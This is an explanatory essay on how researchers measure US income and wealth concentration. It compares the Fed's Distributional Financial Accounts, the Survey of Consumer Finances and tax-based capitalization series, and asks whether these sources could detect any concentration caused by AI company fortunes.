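# Measuring whether advanced AI is concentrating income and wealth

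## Income, wealth and top shares

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of all household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's quarterly wealth accounts began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). That October, the Federal Reserve published its latest survey of family finances and described wealth inequality in the summary as "little changed" (Bureaucracy Times, *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree*, 2026).

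The record comes from the Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA), and the less alarming finding comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF). The two sources are not independent, because the Fed builds the DFA by combining national balance-sheet totals with the SCF, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

Economists have argued for decades about how much US income and wealth goes to the people at the top, and the debate now includes AI because some AI companies have become very valuable. Some people expect AI to enrich a small group of owners, while others expect cheap AI to spread skills and earnings widely. Testing these predictions requires measuring concentration, but the United States has no register of who owns what. Researchers fill the gaps in the data with assumptions, and most of their disagreements are about which assumptions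 to use.

### Flows and stocks

Income is the money that people receive over a period, usually a year (a flow). Wealth, or net worth, is the market value of what a household owns minus what it owes at one moment (a stock). A young surgeon with student loans can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple in a paid-off house can have low income and high wealth.

Wealth is more unequally distributed than income. In the 2022 SCF, the top 1% of households had 35% of wealth, 22% of income and 18% of earnings, according to *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States*, which the economist Ríos-Rull co-wrote. Wealth and income inequality can also move in opposite directions. In the same analysis, income inequality rose between 2016 and 2022, but the top 1%'s wealth share fell from 39% to 35% because house prices rose and houses are most of what middle-class families own.

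The trend in income reversed between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. After inflation, median family income rose 7% and mean income fell 6%, which the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) interprets as a slight fall in income inequality. Some of that fall is probably due to the timing of the surveys. Interviewers ask about the previous calendar year, so the comparison starts from 2021, and Bureaucracy Times points to a Congressional Budget Office finding that Americans realized more capital gains in 2021 than in any year since at least 1979. Top incomes tend to fall after a peak in capital gains, whatever happens to other incomes.

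Capital gains complicate the distinction between wealth, which is a stock, and income, which is a flow. A founder whose shares rise in value by $10 billion, and who sells none of them, is $10 billion wealthier but has no gain to report on a tax return. This unrealized gain becomes taxable income when the founder sells, which may be decades later or never.

Many series in this field divide up national income, which is everything a country's residents earn from work and capital in a year, after depreciation. It excludes capital gains but includes profits that companies keep, employers' payments for health insurance and other income that doesn't appear on tax returns. The economist Angus Deaton, quoted in Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, calls the income missing from tax returns "the other half of national income" and says that the assumptions researchers use to allocate it often seem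 arbitrary.

Pretax income is roughly what people receive before the government taxes them or pays them benefits, and posttax income is what they have afterwards. The broadest posttax measures also count public spending on things like defence and schools as people's income, so researchers have to decide how to divide it among them. If a government taxed AI profits heavily and paid the money out as benefits, the top posttax share would fall, but the pretax share might not change. The choice of measure already affects how much estimates disagree. The two best-known rival series, by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (PSZ) and by Gerald Auten and David Splinter (AS), differ by 2 percentage points on how much the top 1%'s pretax share rose between 1960 and 2019, and by 5 points on how much its posttax share rose.

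### Whose share, and of what

A top share is the fraction of all income or wealth that goes to a top group, such as the richest 1%. Data sources count different units. The DFA use households, meaning everyone who lives at one address. The SCF uses families, which it defines as the economically dominant person or couple in a home plus whoever shares their finances, so someone living alone counts as a family. Tax data use tax units, meaning a single person or a married couple filing together, with their dependants. Two unmarried partners who share a flat are therefore one household but two tax units.

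Changes in marriage rates can shift a top income share even if nobody's income changes. If marriage declines among everyone except the rich, people who would have filed one return as a couple file two instead. The number of tax units grows, so the top 1% includes more units and its share rises slightly. Brookings lists the correction for this among the less controversial ones.

How high the cut-off is set matters more. In the DFA, the top 0.1% is 136,779 households, worth an average of about $204 million each, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. Their combined wealth more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%.

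The reason seems to be what each group owns. More than half of the top 0.1%'s assets are stocks and mutual funds. The rest of the top 1%, with nine times as many households, holds about the same dollar amount of stocks but more than twice as much real estate and seven times as much in workplace retirement accounts. When share prices rise faster than house prices, the top 0.1%'s wealth grows faster than that of the rest of the top 1%.

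The DFA do not report separately on the top 0.001%, which would be about 1,400 households. Fortunes that large often consist mostly of shares in one company, so the group's wealth can jump when the share prices of a handful of firms rise. Such a jump may barely change the wealth shares of broader groups. If a group holds 1% of the nation's wealth and doubles its share, that alone adds at most one percentage point to the share of the top 1%.

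The people in each of these groups change over time. The DFA count whoever is in the top 0.1% in a given quarter, as Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov. A top share can therefore rise even with a lot of turnover, as founders and early employees of new companies replace the owners of declining ones.

### Level and trend

Two estimates of a top share can differ in level (how high the share is in a given year) without differing in trend (how much it has changed). Capital gains affect both. Using tax returns, *Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman 2026) reports that the top 1%'s share of income rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019 without capital gains, and from 10.0% to 21.1% with realized gains. Including realized gains therefore makes the rise 1.5 percentage points larger.

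The treatment of tax evasion affects the level of the top 1% share more than its rise. The same authors estimate that, compared with their own method, AS's allocation of unreported income lowers the share by 0.6 percentage points in 1979 and 0.8 points in 2019. It therefore reduces the rise between those years by only 0.2 points.

For measuring AI's effect, the trend in wealth concentration matters more than the level. A method that misses the same portion of wealth every year will get the level wrong but the trend about right. If the missing portion grows, the trend becomes unreliable too. Stakes in unlisted AI companies are an obvious candidate for a growing omission, since very little of that wealth existed a decade ago.

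### Three questions

Public discussion tends to run three questions together: whether concentration is rising, whether AI is the cause, and whether existing data could tell.

The Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) show fairly clearly that wealth has become more concentrated in recent years. The top 1% held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), after several years in which the share had levelled off. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 32.5%. The DFA use only one method, however, and the results of the Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) are a reason not to rely on the DFA alone.

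Answering the second question requires a comparison with a world without an AI boom, which nobody can observe. Technology companies drove much of the rise in share prices. But Zwick also told Osmonbekov that high interest rates had slowed the housing market, which holds back families whose wealth is in their homes, and he suspects that the split within the top 1% is "an artifact of the very specific economic shocks" of the moment. Other forces could also hide AI's effect. If AI concentrated wealth while something else spread it, as house prices did between 2016 and 2022, the measured share could stay flat.

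The third question, which comes up less often but probably should come first, is whether a method can detect the kind of wealth being studied. Zwick noted that the DFA assume every group holds the same mix of stocks, so they cannot show whether the top 0.1% owns more AI shares than the rest of the top 1%. If a method cannot detect a kind of fortune, a flat trend in its results is very weak evidence that such fortunes do not exist.

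### How AI could concentrate income and wealth, or spread them

Federal Reserve Governor Barr described several scenarios in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* He said it was unclear which would occur.

Firms could replace labour with capital by buying AI instead of hiring people, which would move income from workers to owners. Barr saw little evidence so far of job losses across the whole economy, and some evidence that young workers were finding it harder to get into certain occupations. A few firms could also end up with most of the profits. AI development rewards whoever has the most data and computing power, and AI itself speeds up work on the next model, so an early lead may grow. If returns go mainly to those firms' shareholders, wealth concentrates even if wages don't fall.

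AI could instead help the less skilled most. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang that Barr cites, professionals did short writing and analysis tasks about 40% faster with AI, the quality of their work rose 18%, and those who had done worst without AI improved most. AI could also make it easier to start a business without accounting or coding skills, and it could create new occupations. Competition could turn AI into a commodity that every small firm can afford.

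These routes affect different statistics. If AI replaces workers, that should show up in labour's share of national income. Profits count in national income when a company earns them, but they appear on an owner's tax return only when the company pays them out or, if it is a partnership or similar firm, passes them through. Ownership shows up in wealth, possibly before the company has earned any profits, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect. Cheap AI would benefit people partly through lower prices, which top shares do not measure.

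### A formula for adding new income or wealth

Much of what follows comes down to one piece of arithmetic. Start with a total Y, of which the top group has some share. Add an amount S, and let s be the part of S that goes to the top. Then:

new top share = old top share × Y/(Y+S) + s × S/(Y+S)

If AI adds income S to existing total income Y, and the top group receives a share s of the added income, the group's new share of total income is a weighted average of its old share and s. The change in its share is (s − old share) × S/(Y+S), so the top share rises only if s exceeds the old share.

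Take a country with $100 trillion of household wealth, of which the top 1% hold $30 trillion, and let AI companies create some more.

| New wealth (S) | Part going to the top (s) | Top 1% now hold | New total | New top share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 trillion | 60% | $36 trillion | $110 trillion | 32.7% |
| $10 trillion | 30% | $33 trillion | $110 trillion | 30.0% |
| $10 trillion | 20% | $32 trillion | $110 trillion | 29.1% |
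| $1 trillion | 100% | $31 trillion | $101 trillion | 30.7% |

In the third row, the top 1% receive twenty times what an equal division would give them, and their share of the total still falls. In the last row, they receive everything, but their share rises by less than a percentage point because the amount added is small relative to the total. The table also assumes that the old $100 trillion does not change. If AI companies grow by taking business from other firms, those firms lose value, and that loss is also divided between the top 1% and everyone else.

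S can also be existing income that researchers add to what they found on tax returns, which is how Piketty and colleagues use the formula. One such item is the excess depreciation of partnerships, the amount by which their tax deductions for depreciation exceed the real loss in value of their assets. In 2019 it came to 2.2% of national income. s is 65% under PSZ's allocation and 11% under AS's. This one difference in assumptions creates a gap of 1.2 points in the top 1% share (54 points × 2.2%).

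The households at the top after new wealth is added may not be the ones that were there before, and this affects how s counts new fortunes. When a household enters the top group, its fortune raises the group's holdings only by the amount by which it exceeds the fortune it replaces. For example, if ten households hold 100 in total, the top 10% is one household. Household A has 30 and household B has 15. B then founds a company and gains 20, which puts it first with 35 out of 120, and the top share falls from 30% to 29.2%. B received all of the new wealth, but s is only 25%, because the top holding rose from 30 to 35, which is 5 of the 20 added.

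## Estimating wealth from income tax returns

Americans do not have to tell the government what they own, but each year they report the interest, dividends, rents and business profits from their assets. Capitalization uses that income to estimate what the assets are worth. In an example from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), a taxpayer who reports $200 of interest at a 5% rate has a bond worth $4,000.

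Tax returns have a big advantage over surveys because they cover all the richest families, not just a sample. But the tax return in this example shows only the $200, so researchers have to estimate the 5%, and much of the argument about capitalization is over how to do that.

### From income to wealth

The series that started the current debate comes from Saez and Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*. Their method has five steps:

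1. Sort the capital income on each return by type. Saez and Zucman used nine types, including dividends, taxable interest, rents and partnership profits.
2. For each type, look up how much of the underlying asset all households own in the Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve's balance sheet for the whole economy. Divide that by the income of this type on all tax returns. The result is the capitalization factor. In 2000, households owned about $5 trillion of assets that paid taxable interest and reported about $200 billion of interest, so the factor was 25, which is the same as an average interest rate of 4%.
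3. Multiply each taxpayer's income by the factor. Someone with $1,000 of interest in 2000 gets $25,000 of interest-paying assets.
4. Add the assets that pay no taxable income, mainly homes and pensions, and subtract debts. Saez and Zucman spread these across taxpayers using surveys, property taxes, wages and pension payments.
5. Rank everyone by estimated wealth, add up what the top group owns, and divide by the national total.

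As a formula, the wealth of person i is:

Wᵢ = β₁yᵢ₁ + β₂yᵢ₂ + … + nᵢ, where βₖ = Aₖ/Yₖ = 1/rₖ

Here yᵢₖ is the person's income from asset class k, Aₖ is the nation's holdings of that class, Yₖ is the total income taxpayers report from it, and rₖ is the average return. The last term, nᵢ, is the value of homes, pensions and other assets without taxable income, minus debts.

Because the estimates must add up to the national total, using the same factor for everyone divides the asset in proportion to the income. The method assigns 10% of all interest-paying assets to a group that reports 10% of all taxable interest, whether the average interest rate is 1% or 10%. The estimate is wrong only if the group's own rate differs from the average. The factor therefore does not have to be a realistic price for the asset. In 2000 it was 37 for rents but only 7 for partnership profits, because partners'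 profits include pay for their own work.

Shareholdings are hard to estimate from tax returns because shares reward their owners through both dividends and capital gains. In 2000, households' shareholdings were 54 times the dividends on their tax returns, but only 10 times the sum of dividends and realized gains. Including gains uses more information, but a woman who sells her business when she retires will look extremely rich that year and much less rich in every other. Saez and Zucman compromised by ranking people on dividends alone, then using both dividends and gains to work out what each group owned. The choice of method made little difference to the top 0.1%'s estimated share of wealth in 2012, which was 21.6% using dividends only, 23.6% counting gains in full, and 22.1% with the compromise. All three methods need the owner to have received a dividend or sold something.

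By these estimates, the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012. In 2012, the group consisted of about 160,000 tax units, each worth more than $20 million.

Saez and Zucman tested whether one factor per asset class was good enough, using three sources that record both income and wealth: the SCF, estate tax returns matched to the dead person's income tax returns, and the tax returns of charitable foundations. In all three, returns within an asset class were similar across groups, and the top wealth shares estimated by capitalizing income were close to the true ones. The estimates for individuals were poor, but the errors cancelled out over groups of thousands of families. Errors are less likely to cancel out in very small groups, and they won't cancel out if those at the top are all in the same direction.

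### Interest rates at the top

Suppose an investor reports $1 million of interest. She owns $100 million of bonds if they pay 1%, but about $29 million if they pay 3.5%.

The same gap of 2.5 percentage points would matter much less if interest rates were high. At 8%, $1 million of interest implies $12.5 million of bonds, and at 10.5% it implies $9.5 million, which is 24% less. By comparison, raising the assumed rate from 1% to 3.5% cuts the estimate by 71%. The same assumption could therefore cause a small error in the 1980s but a large one after 2008, when interest rates were close to zero.

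For a group, the correction is simple:

share of the asset = share of the income × (average return ÷ the group's return)

If the top 1% report half of all taxable interest and earn the average rate, they own half of all interest-paying assets. If they earn 3.5 times the average rate, they own only a seventh.

In *Top Wealth in America*, Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023) used confidential tax records to trace the sources of people's interest income. They linked taxpayers to the banks, partnerships, trusts and private borrowers that paid them interest, producing 3.2 billion records for 2001 to 2016. Most people got the bulk of their interest from banks, but the 0.01% with the highest incomes got only a little over a tenth of theirs from banks and most of the rest from partnerships, such as funds that buy the debt of troubled companies.

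Those partnerships tend to pay much more than a savings account. To estimate the rate, Smith and colleagues took the partnerships that paid out at least 99% of their income as interest and divided that interest by the partnerships' total assets. They could not do the same for a partnership that held both bonds and shares, because its tax return does not list the bonds separately. In 2016 the rates ranged from 0.3% on the bank deposits of less wealthy people to 6–7% on the interest-paying partnerships of people at the top. So a dollar of bank interest in the bottom 90% implied $312 of deposits, while a dollar of interest from a partnership near the top could imply as little as $14 of assets.

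Across all their interest-paying assets, the top 0.01% by wealth earned about 3.8%, roughly 3.5 times the average, and the bottom 90% earned about 0.8%. Smith and colleagues also estimated the rates without the partnership sample, by measuring how closely each group's interest income moved with interest rates and credit risk in the bond market. This again put the top rate at about 3.5 times the average for 2016, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.3.

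Using the estimated interest rates instead of a single rate reduces the measured interest-paying assets of the top 0.1% in 2016 from 6.4% to 2.2% of all household wealth.

It also changes the trend. Under the single-rate method, the factor for interest rose from between 14 and 25 in the 1990s to 126 in 2016, as average rates fell. Ordinary savers' interest nearly disappeared in those years, while rich investors kept earning a decent return on riskier debt, so a growing share of taxable interest went to the top. Many savers also moved money from bank deposits into money-market and bond funds, whose payments count as dividends for tax purposes. Both changes concentrate taxable interest without necessarily concentrating bond ownership, but the single-rate method treats them as a rise in the top's share of bonds.

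Smith and colleagues also valued partnerships and similar firms one by one, which raised the part of top wealth that consists of private businesses. Some of that wealth belongs to owners whose firms report tax losses. The 2016 method leaves out losses, so it assigns these owners no business wealth.

The table gives the published estimates for individual adults in 2016, with couples' wealth split equally. Smith and colleagues calculated the first row themselves, to show what their data would imply if returns did not vary. The last row replaces the richest 400 couples or single people in their estimates with the 400 richest Americans according to *Forbes* magazine.

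| Series | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | Top 0.001% | Rise in top 0.1% share since 1989 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One return per asset class | 38.9% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 8.6 |
| Saez and Zucman, revised in 2020 | 36.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 4.1% | 6.3 |
| Smith and colleagues | 33.7% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 4.6 |
| Smith and colleagues, with *Forbes* | 34.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 4.9 |

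Every row shows high and rising concentration, but the rows differ by a factor of almost two in how much the share of the top 0.1% rose after 1989.

### How the two sides moved closer

The first draft of this work made a stronger claim than the journal article. In the July draft, Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2019) wrote that allowing returns to vary halved the estimated rise in top wealth shares since 1980. The journal article concludes that varying returns do not change "the fundamental story". Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting year. With varying returns, the top 0.1% share rose 4.6 points from 1989, about half the 8.6-point rise under equal returns. If the starting point is the 1978 low, the rise was 8.6 points instead of 13.0, or about two-thirds as large.

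The estimates also changed between draft and publication. Saez and Zucman (2020), in *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality*, pointed out that a 2020 draft had the wealth share of the top 0.1% rising by only 0.9 percentage points between 2001 and 2016, compared with 4.3 points in the SCF. In the published article, the rise is 2.3 points.

In 2016, Saez and Zucman noticed that rich people in the matched estate data seemed to earn a higher interest rate than others after the financial crisis, but they used this only in supplementary estimates. In 2020 they also revised their main series, applying a higher rate to the rich for the years since 2008. They still thought their critics' rates were too high, because neither the estate data nor the SCF showed such a large premium.

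Smith and colleagues answered these and earlier criticisms in *Response to Saez and Zucman (2020)'s "Comments on Smith Zidar Zwick (2020)"* (2021). They rejected the revised premium, which they put at 1.4 times the average rate, and argued that researchers using the survey and estate data had divided interest by the wrong total. That total included money-market and bond funds, which rich people hold a lot of and which pay dividends rather than interest. Leaving those funds out raised the 2016 interest rate of the top 0.1% in the SCF from 2.3% to 3.9%. The standard error was one percentage point, though, so the survey alone cannot give a precise rate.

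By 2022, the two sides agreed about most of the distribution. The top 0.01%, a group of about 24,000 adults, accounted for 2.2 percentage points of the 2.6-point gap between their estimates of the top 1%'s share of wealth in 2016.

### Owners who receive no dividends

Saez and Zucman (2022), in a paper also called *Top Wealth in America*, tried to explain the remaining gap, starting with shares. For 2016, the method of Smith and colleagues effectively multiplies a person's dividends by about 33 and realized gains by 3.7. Saez and Zucman applied these multiples to people whose true holdings are public because anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company must disclose it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

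Warren Buffett's stake in Berkshire Hathaway was worth $72 billion, but the method values it at zero because it paid no dividend and he sold none of it. The method values Mark Zuckerberg's $53 billion of Facebook shares at $1.2 billion and Jeff Bezos's $61 billion of Amazon shares at $5.3 billion, and these estimates are above zero only because both men sold some shares. It values all the disclosed stakes of the *Forbes* 400 at about $400 billion, when their market value was $865 billion. Saez and Zucman therefore say it understates billionaires' shareholdings by a factor of 2.1. It can also overstate a stake in a company that pays large dividends, and it values Sheldon Adelson's $19 billion stake in the casino company Las Vegas Sands at $35 billion.

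The problem is probably worse for unlisted companies. Most of the largest are C-corporations, which pay tax on their own profits, and their owners can put off personal income tax by leaving the profits in the company. Saez and Zucman valued Koch Industries, Cargill and Dell together at $289 billion by comparing their revenues with those of listed companies. Capitalizing the three companies' dividends gives $31 billion.

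In *Report on "Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination"* (2022), Smith and colleagues did not dispute that the method fails for people like Buffett, but replied that every capitalization series has the same problem. The 2016 method of Saez and Zucman also gives zero for an owner with no dividends or realized gains, because it multiplies that income by a factor. Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison for the five largest shareholders using the older methods and found that those estimates were also off by an order of magnitude.

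This seems right, and an oddity in the older series supports it. The 2016 method roughly matched the total wealth of the *Forbes* 400, but according to Smith and colleagues, it did so by assigning the top 0.001% $1.9 trillion of interest-paying assets, 55% of their estimated wealth. People that rich mostly own companies, so the method overestimated their bonds, which offset its underestimate of their shares.

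Saez and Zucman's revised series avoids the undercount by scaling the wealth of the top 400 to match *Forbes*, a source outside the tax data. Smith and colleagues had also published a version that uses *Forbes*, shown in the last row of the table. It raises the share of the top 0.001% by 0.9 points to 4.1%, the same as Saez and Zucman's estimate. Smith and colleagues kept it out of their main series partly because one entry on the list can represent a whole family. They estimate that the 400 entries might represent about 2,370 adults, so treating each fortune as one person's would overstate concentration.

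So researchers now largely agree on the existence and size of this error in 2016, but they disagree about whether the main series should include the correction.

The error is much smaller for the top 1%, where adding *Forbes* raises the share by only 0.6 points. The estimates have to add up to the national total, so the method assigns Zuckerberg's missing $52 billion to people who do receive dividends or realize gains, many of whom are also in the top 1%. A capitalization series could therefore get the top 1% share about right while attributing a founder's fortune to thousands of other shareholders.

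These estimates may miss start-ups altogether. When Smith and colleagues wrote, the Financial Accounts left out closely held C-corporations with revenues below $1 billion to $2 billion. If investors value an AI company with hardly any revenue at $50 billion and nobody has sold shares, the founder's tax return shows no income from it. The national total leaves the company out too, so its value isn't assigned to anyone.

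Saez and Zucman expect the undercount to grow, because the 2018 cut in the corporate tax rate to 21% gave more owners a reason to use C-corporations. Smith and colleagues replied that the same logic applies before the 1986 tax reform, when owners also had good reasons to keep profits inside companies. If estimated top shares were too low then as well, the rise since the 1960s is smaller than either series shows.

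### What interest do private funds pay?

The argument about interest rates is harder to settle. Smith and colleagues take their high rate for partnerships from funds that earn only interest, and Saez and Zucman argue that such funds are unusual. In 2016 these funds paid out $6 billion, about 3% of all the interest that partnerships distributed. Saez and Zucman guess that American households received only $1 billion to $2 billion of that. This would be around 5% of the interest that reached households through partnerships and similar entities, so the rate for the other 95% is an extrapolation.

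Saez and Zucman offered American hedge funds as a better guide. These funds held about $1 trillion of interest-bearing assets in 2016, and Saez and Zucman calculated from market yields that the assets earned about 2%, not 6%. Capitalizing partnership interest at 2.5% raises the estimated interest-bearing assets of the top 0.01% by a factor of 1.6.

Cash explains some of that low yield. About $300 billion of the trillion was in currency, deposits, money-market shares and similar holdings that paid 0.5% or less. Without them, the average yield in Saez and Zucman's figures would be about 2.7%, still less than half of 6%.

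Smith and colleagues replied that hedge funds are a poor guide to what rich individuals own, since pension funds, endowments and foreign governments also invest in them. They cited official statistics in which American individuals held just 11% of the funds' net assets. Saez and Zucman put households' share of domestic hedge funds at between 42.5% and 90%. The figures probably differ so much because Saez and Zucman exclude offshore funds, which mostly serve investors who pay no US tax.

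They also checked what each interest rate would imply for total holdings. The top 0.1% received about $16 billion of interest from private funds in 2016. At a rate of 6% to 7%, this group would have held $230 billion to $270 billion of debt through these funds. The SCF category most likely to include these funds totals $620 billion for the top 0.1%, and it covers shares as well as debt. If the true rate were half as high, the debt alone would be about $500 billion, leaving only about $120 billion for the shares.

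Finally, they pointed out that their second estimate, which is based on bond market movements, uses all taxable interest rather than 5% of it, and that Saez and Zucman had not addressed this estimate. The matched estate data that Saez and Zucman prefer are sparse. In 2016 the data included about 700 estates worth more than $20 million, with $117 million of interest in total.

Saez and Zucman have a good case that 6% is too high for partnership interest in general, because a fund that holds only debt is more likely to specialize in risky debt than one that holds both bonds and shares. But this doesn't show that the overall rate at the top is as low as they think, because the bond-market estimate is similar and doesn't rely on debt-only funds. Better evidence would have to come from the mixed funds, but their tax returns don't show how much of their assets are bonds.

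The two sides also disagree about how to value private businesses. Saez and Zucman think Smith and colleagues' firm-by-firm valuations are too low for large firms, especially when one partnership owns another. Smith and colleagues answer that Saez and Zucman did not produce new estimates to support this, and that the firm-by-firm valuations already add up to more than the official total.

With *Forbes* included, the two estimates of the top 0.01%'s wealth share in 2016 are 9.3% and 8.0%. The 1.3-point gap is due to these disputes over interest and private businesses.

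### The years since 2016

The estimates of Smith and colleagues stop in 2016, so the two series can be compared only up to then. Saez and Zucman's update log, *US Distributional National Accounts*, describes a September 2020 release that extended their series to 2019. The debate over wealth seems to have gone fairly quiet after 2022. In August 2026, Piketty and colleagues defended their estimates of income instead. In May 2026, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth still described Saez and Zucman's method as assuming similar returns for rich and poor, but their main series has not made that assumption since 2020.

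The interest-rate dispute may matter less for AI fortunes than it did for the years after 2008, since those fortunes consist mainly of shares.

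## The Federal Reserve's survey and its quarterly wealth accounts

The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) has asked families what they own every three years since 1989, so it doesn't have to infer wealth from tax returns. A founder whose shares pay no dividends can tell an interviewer what she thinks they are worth, so the survey could in principle pick up fortunes that capitalization values at zero. But it can do so only if the Fed finds these founders and they agree to be interviewed.

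### Finding rich families and getting them to answer

A simple random sample of 4,600 families would include about 46 from the top 1%, and the estimate for around a third of the nation's wealth would depend on those 46. The Fed therefore combines two samples. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022* (Aladangady, Bricker and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3,298 of the 4,602 interviews in the 2022 survey came from a random sample of areas across the country, which is good enough for measuring things that many people own, such as homes and cars. The other 1,304 came from a "list sample", which the Fed draws from tax records so that it contains far more wealthy families than a random sample would. The 2025 survey was slightly smaller, with 4,367 interviews.

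Interviewers go through the family's finances item by item, which took a median of 110 minutes in 2022 and more than three hours in some complicated cases. People who don't know an amount, or don't want to reveal it, can give a range. Owners of private businesses estimate what their firms are worth. In *Rates of return on private and public businesses*, Bricker, Moore and Volz (2025) checked those estimates against outside totals.

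Wealthy people often refuse to take part. In 2022, 42% of households in the area sample completed an interview, down from 60% in 2019. The rate was 27% in the list sample and only around 20% among the families estimated from tax records to be the wealthiest.

The Fed tries to correct for this by giving each interview a weight equal to the number of American families it represents. The average weight in 2022 was about 28,500, but rich families have much smaller weights because the Fed samples so many of them. The Fed has tax records for the people on its list who refuse, so it can see what kinds of families are missing and give more weight to similar ones who took part, which most surveys can't do. The correction still assumes that people with similar tax records have similar wealth whether or not they agree to an interview.

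Using tax records to decide who is probably rich also has some of the same problems as capitalization. A founder with a modest salary who has never sold a share may look ordinary in those records, which would make her unlikely to be in the list sample. If the area sample happened to include her, she could represent tens of thousands of families, and the survey would overstate how common fortunes like hers are.

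For privacy reasons, the Fed does not sample anyone in the *Forbes* 400. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* puts Elon Musk's fortune at $668 billion, about 0.4% of all household wealth, so excluding him alone slightly affects even the measured share of the top 1%. The Fed's wealth figures also omit most stock options, a common form of pay at start-ups.

The survey is also subject to sampling error. Mean net worth in the 2022 survey was $1,063,700, with a standard error of $23,200, or 2.2%. If all of that uncertainty were about the wealth of the top 1%, who held 35% of the total, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points for their share (2.2% × 65%) and about 2 points for the change in their share between two such surveys. These figures are rough and probably high, because some of the uncertainty is about everyone else's wealth. Even so, the survey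 could easily miss a one-point rise in the top 1%'s share.

### Turning the survey into quarterly accounts

The Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) fill the three-year gaps between surveys. Batty, Bricker and colleagues (2020), in *The Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States*, explain how the Fed builds them:

1. Align the categories. The Fed's national balance sheet has 19 lines for what households own and owe, and the Fed builds a matching measure for each line from the survey answers. Homes are easy. Pensions that promise a fixed income are harder, because the survey does not record what they are worth, so the Fed estimates this from people's benefits, wages, ages and years in the plan. It also reweights the survey to include the wealth of the *Forbes* 400.
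2. Estimate what each wealth group held in the quarters without a survey. The Fed interpolates between surveys and extrapolates after the latest one.
3. Calculate each group's share of every line and apply it to the national total. If the top 1% have half of all shares in the adjusted survey, they get half of the shares on the national balance sheet.

The alignment seems to work well. In 2019, total household assets in the two sources were within about 2% of each other. If the DFA had used the survey's totals instead of the national ones, the top 1%'s average share of wealth in the 2010s would have been 30.9% rather than 31.0%.

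The second step matters more for recent figures. For each group and each type of asset, the Fed assumes that

Xₜ = βZₜ + uₜ

Here Xₜ is the group's holdings per household in quarter t, Zₜ is a set of quarterly indicators, β is how the group's holdings have moved with them in the past, and uₜ is whatever the indicators don't explain. The indicators always include the national total for the asset. For most assets the Fed adds the S&P 500 index of share prices, and for some it adds house prices or interest rates.

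In a survey quarter the estimate has to equal the survey figure, which determines u. The Fed treats u as a random walk, meaning that the best guess for its future value is its current one. Between surveys, the estimate of u therefore moves in a straight line from one value to the next, and after the latest survey it stays where it was. This gives a simple rule for extrapolation:

Xₜ = X at the last survey + β × (change in Z since then)

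Suppose the top 1% held $50 of the country's $100 of shares at the last survey, and in the past they have owned 55 cents of each additional dollar. If the total rises to $140, the estimate for the top 1% is $50 + 0.55 × $40 = $72, or 51.4% of all shares. But if the boom is in AI companies that the top 1% own an unusually large part of, they might actually have gotten 70 cents of each additional dollar, which would give them $78, or 55.7%. The DFA would keep showing 51.4% until the next survey.

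So an AI boom raises the top share in the DFA, but only by as much as an ordinary stock market boom of the same size would. None of the indicators that Batty and colleagues list tracks individual fortunes. The estimates of β also rest on little data, since there were just 12 surveys between 1989 and 2022.

Bricker, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *The Business Cycle Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, found that differences in exposure to asset prices account for most of the cyclical variation in the wealth distribution. But they used the Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA), which the Fed estimates partly from asset prices between surveys, so some of this result is built into the data.

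Batty and colleagues tested the method by removing each survey from 2001 to 2016 in turn and estimating the missing year from the surveys on either side. The estimated share of the top 1% was off by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, with an average error of 1.1. The test was harder than ordinary interpolation because the gap between surveys was six years instead of three. Extrapolation is harder in another way, because no later survey constrains the estimate.

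They also tried extrapolating into the financial crisis, using no survey after 2007. For early 2009, the method correctly predicted a large fall in the top 1%'s wealth but underestimated it by about $1 trillion, or 5% of the group's pre-recession wealth. Misallocating 5% of the top 1%'s wealth today would change the group's share of total wealth by about 1.6 percentage points.

### A record in one source and little change in the other

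According to the St. Louis Fed, the DFA's record 32.5% came out on 18 September. The Fed published the 2025 SCF, which found little change, on 9 October.

The DFA's record of 32.5% is lower than the survey's 35% for 2022 and 39% for 2016, mainly because the DFA include fixed-income pensions, annuities and life insurance, which the survey does not measure directly. Batty and colleagues found that in the 2010s the top 1% held 32.6% of the wealth that the survey does measure, but only 15.8% of the rest. The 32.5% is therefore a record only within the DFA, and it is more useful to compare changes in the two sources than their levels.

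Differences in coverage can also affect how the top share changes over time. When stock prices rise sharply, pensions and insurance become a smaller part of total wealth, which raises the top share in the DFA but not in the survey. This effect is probably small. If pensions and insurance had shrunk from 12% to 10% of total wealth since 2022, the top 1%'s share would have risen by only about 0.3 points.

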